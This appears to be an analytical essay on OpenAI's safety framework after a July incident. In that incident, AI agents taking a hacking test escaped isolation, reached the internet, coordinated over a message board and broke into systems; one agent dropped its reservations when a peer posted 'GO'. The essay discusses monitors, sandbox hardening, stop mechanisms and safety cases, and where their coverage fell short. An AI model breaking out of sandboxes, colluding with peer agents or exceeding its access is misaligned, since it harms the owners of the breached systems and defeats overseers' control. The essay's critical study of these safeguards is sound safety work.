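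OpenAI's description of the decoy test doesn't mention other agents. In July, one agent dropped its reservations when a peer posted "GO", so a model that behaves well alone could still behave badly in a group. The test also measures only whether a model tries to break in. Astra is much better than Sol at breaking out of sandboxes, so an attempt by Astra would be more likely to succeed.

As well as relying on Astra to behave well, OpenAI runs classifiers on its reasoning and actions, both during development and in products, and these can stop an agent automatically. OpenAI says the safeguards its products had at the time would have prevented the July attack. If that is right, the company already had adequate safeguards but was not using them where they were needed.

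### Why the July agents fell outside the rules

Some of the agents in the July attack ran on Sol, which OpenAI had rated High, and most ran on an internal research model that OpenAI describes as comparable in scale to Sol. None used Astra. OpenAI did not give a cyber rating for the research model in its August account. The rules for Critical models therefore did not apply to any of these agents, at least officially.

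According to Platformer, some AI safety experts took the attack as a sign that OpenAI's models had reached Critical. The agents had found zero-days and carried out a long intrusion with no human help, which sounds much like the second condition for Critical, a novel attack carried out from start to finish. But hundreds of agents did this together over several days by sharing notes, and OpenAI's threshold refers to what "a model" can do without specifying how many copies of it may work together. The case for Critical is strong if the group's combined work counts, but if testers must judge one agent at a time, a group could cross the threshold without any of its members doing so.

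Even a High rating should have brought some protection, because OpenAI requires safeguards against misalignment for the "large-scale internal deployment" of a model with High cyber capabilities. Tens of thousands of agents is large-scale by any ordinary standard, but it is unclear whether an evaluation counts as a deployment.

In OpenAI's usage, training or evaluating a model probably doesn't count as internal deployment. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published in October, calls the places where the company trains and evaluates models "research settings". OpenAI's November post *Managing frontier AI risk* treats research and internal deployment as separate stages. This fits the everyday meaning of deployment, since people normally test a product before they deploy it.

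But the rule's purpose suggests the opposite. OpenAI said it was worried that a capable model might get past sandboxes and monitors, and that danger comes from running many capable agents on company systems, whatever the staff call the exercise.

There is a good reason to treat tests differently, but only for some safeguards. Testers have to switch off refusals, but a monitor that reads the model's reasoning and alerts a person needn't lower the score. Isolation might lower it if it removes tools that an attacker would have, but ExploitGym was supposed to run without internet access anyway.

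OpenAI thus probably complied with the High rule as written in July, but the rule was too narrow. The framework offered other ways to cover the research model. Version 2 allows OpenAI to apply the framework to significant agents that it uses only internally, and to choose a point during a model's development to assess it if it might pose a severe risk before release. Both options depend on somebody suspecting that the model is dangerous. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, according to OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, the company was not monitoring the model because it had underestimated what the model could do.

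This is a general problem with capability thresholds. A developer tests a model to find out whether it needs stronger safeguards, so it has to run the test before it knows. The safeguards for the test should therefore match what the model could plausibly do, which may be well beyond what earlier tests have shown.

### Safeguards that begin during training

OpenAI's first remedy was to extend monitoring to training and testing. It now monitors all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which a model at least as capable as Sol uses tools, and every use of Astra with tools. Simple detectors check the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to more powerful AI investigators, which use more computing. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring takes about 20% as much computing as the activity being monitored.

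The company aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of the monitor detecting something, and responders then have another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm. Even an hour in total would probably have been fast enough in July. On 19 July, for example, the agents read hundreds of OpenAI's stored secrets more than two and a half hours after the first alert.

This rule would have covered Sol's agents. It would have covered the research model only if OpenAI had recognised that the model was as capable as Sol, and OpenAI got that kind of judgement wrong. A rule covering every training run with tools would avoid this problem, but it would be more burdensome because it would also apply to models too weak to do much harm.

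OpenAI has also tried to make its sandboxes harder to escape. It moved training and testing into offline environments and had its strongest models attack them. The models found ways to escape hardened virtual machines, reach the internet and communicate between tasks meant to be separate. It is better to find such flaws in a deliberate search than in another incident, but finding several is a reason to suspect that others remain.

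By November OpenAI could stop its models much faster. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), the company can halt the output of research runs within 35 seconds of an order, and runs stop automatically if the monitor detects that a model has reached the internet. The automatic stop is probably more valuable, because the delay in July came from people not understanding what they were seeing, and a faster manual stop only helps once someone decides to use it.

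### Safety cases before a training run

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI hopes this documentation will eventually amount to a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) ties safety cases to deploying a system "in a given context". OpenAI's proposal changes that context from a finished product to a model still in training, which may be learning undesirable behaviour.

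The proposal shifts the burden of proof to the team, which has to make a safety case arguing that a run is safe before it can go ahead, even if the model has crossed no threshold. Under a capability threshold, work goes on as usual until a test shows danger.

*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by 卜, describes how this is meant to work. The team in charge of a run argues that its training methods, sandboxes and monitoring are good enough. Someone from another team then looks for flaws in the argument and writes a dissenting report, and the first team has to reply. Senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, review the result, and any one of them can veto the run. If nobody answers a high-priority alert in time, training pauses automatically. OpenAI must also be ready to pause every affected run as soon as a new discovery undermines the argument.

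That last requirement might have prevented the July attack. Some OpenAI staff had seen the message board and the internet access in late May, and either would have undermined a claim that the agents were isolated. But those staff would have had to realise that it mattered and tell the people responsible for the safety case. The dissenting report might help, since it gives somebody a reason to look for such evidence.

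Westover, writing for the AI Futures Project, opposes relying on safety cases at this point. One objection is that they usually block only dangerous deployments, but a company can do harm in other ways, such as by letting thieves steal its methods. Westover compares this to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge, when the brakes may be weaker than expected. OpenAI's version partly avoids this objection because it applies before training.

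The other objection, which is harder to answer, is that nobody yet knows how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe, so reviewers will have to rely on loose judgement while under pressure to approve. Westover expects companies to carry on much as before "but now with a stamp of approval". OpenAI concedes part of this, calling safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubting that they can soon be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. OpenAI's reviewers are its own executives, whereas the scheme Westover criticises would at least use outside auditors.

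Westover would prefer rules that don't depend on judging each model, such as a ban on using any AI model for AI research until six months after it was created. A regulator could check compliance with such a rule fairly easily. But the rule would treat careful and careless companies alike, and it would not have stopped the July agents, which were taking a hacking test. Safety cases at least require someone to examine the run in question. They seem worth having even if they are weak, as long as nobody treats an approved case as proof of safety.

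### Limits on access and outside scrutiny

Limits on who may use a model, like those on Astra's advanced cyber capabilities, protect against misuse, but they would have made no difference in July because no outsider was using the agents. Limits on what agents can reach would have helped if they had held.

Outside investigators usually arrive too late to prevent an incident, but they can correct the company's account of it, as the researchers from METR and Redwood Research did on the agents' motives. OpenAI's September guidelines call for publishing the findings after a serious misalignment incident and telling affected third parties as soon as possible. This promise is useful, but OpenAI still decides which incidents are serious.

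That month OpenAI also asked for outside rules. Lehane's *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026) backed mandatory national safety requirements based on capability. Kanchwala's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* reports that Sam Altman supported independent auditors and shared standards, and said that pacing AI does not mean stopping it. If the national requirements applied only to models on the market, they would have the same gap that left the July agents uncovered.

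OpenAI went further on 30 November, when Altman and Greg Brockman called in *People must remain in control of the future* for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Downes (2026), in a commentary with the same title, quotes their second principle, that passing each new capability threshold "should require demonstrating that sufficient safeguards are in place". This is stricter than the halt rule in version 2, which lets development resume once OpenAI has *specified* the safeguards. If the November wording had applied in August, OpenAI would have had to show that its safeguards worked before it continued training Astra.

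Downes reports that they would measure progress partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of four means, roughly, that the model is as unsure of the next token as if it were choosing among four equally likely ones. Developers can measure this throughout training, long before a model is ready for a hacking test, so it would suit thresholds that apply early. But it measures general ability, and two models with the same score could differ a lot in how well they hack. Downes dismisses the whole proposal as a fancy way of saying "there are no limits". That seems too harsh about the second principle, though the first does allow the limits to rise over time, and OpenAI doesn't want to stop building smarter AI.

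### Anthropic's delay

When OpenAI paused work in August, Anthropic told Axios that its guardrails prevented misaligned behaviour that might require such a pause. This was a bold claim, because Anthropic's own models had broken into outside organisations' systems during tests.

Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reports that by the end of November Anthropic was also delaying its next model, having put off the first stage of training by at least six weeks, from November to January. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, said the delay was mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and was not a response to a particular incident. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve later ones.

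OpenAI interrupted training after an attack and an alarming test result, while Anthropic postponed a run it had not yet started. Anthropic's approach is better suited to the problem exposed in July, because a model can't escape from a test before it has been trained. But Anthropic has described its delay as voluntary, so outsiders have even less to check it against than they had with OpenAI's halt rule.

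Anthropic has tried to address this by inviting evaluators to work inside the company. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says they have access like that of employees, and he wants legislation to require such evaluators, along with audits and speed limits on AI development. Evaluators inside OpenAI in late May might have heard about the message board in time to act on it, but they would also have needed to see why it mattered, which some of OpenAI's own staff did not.
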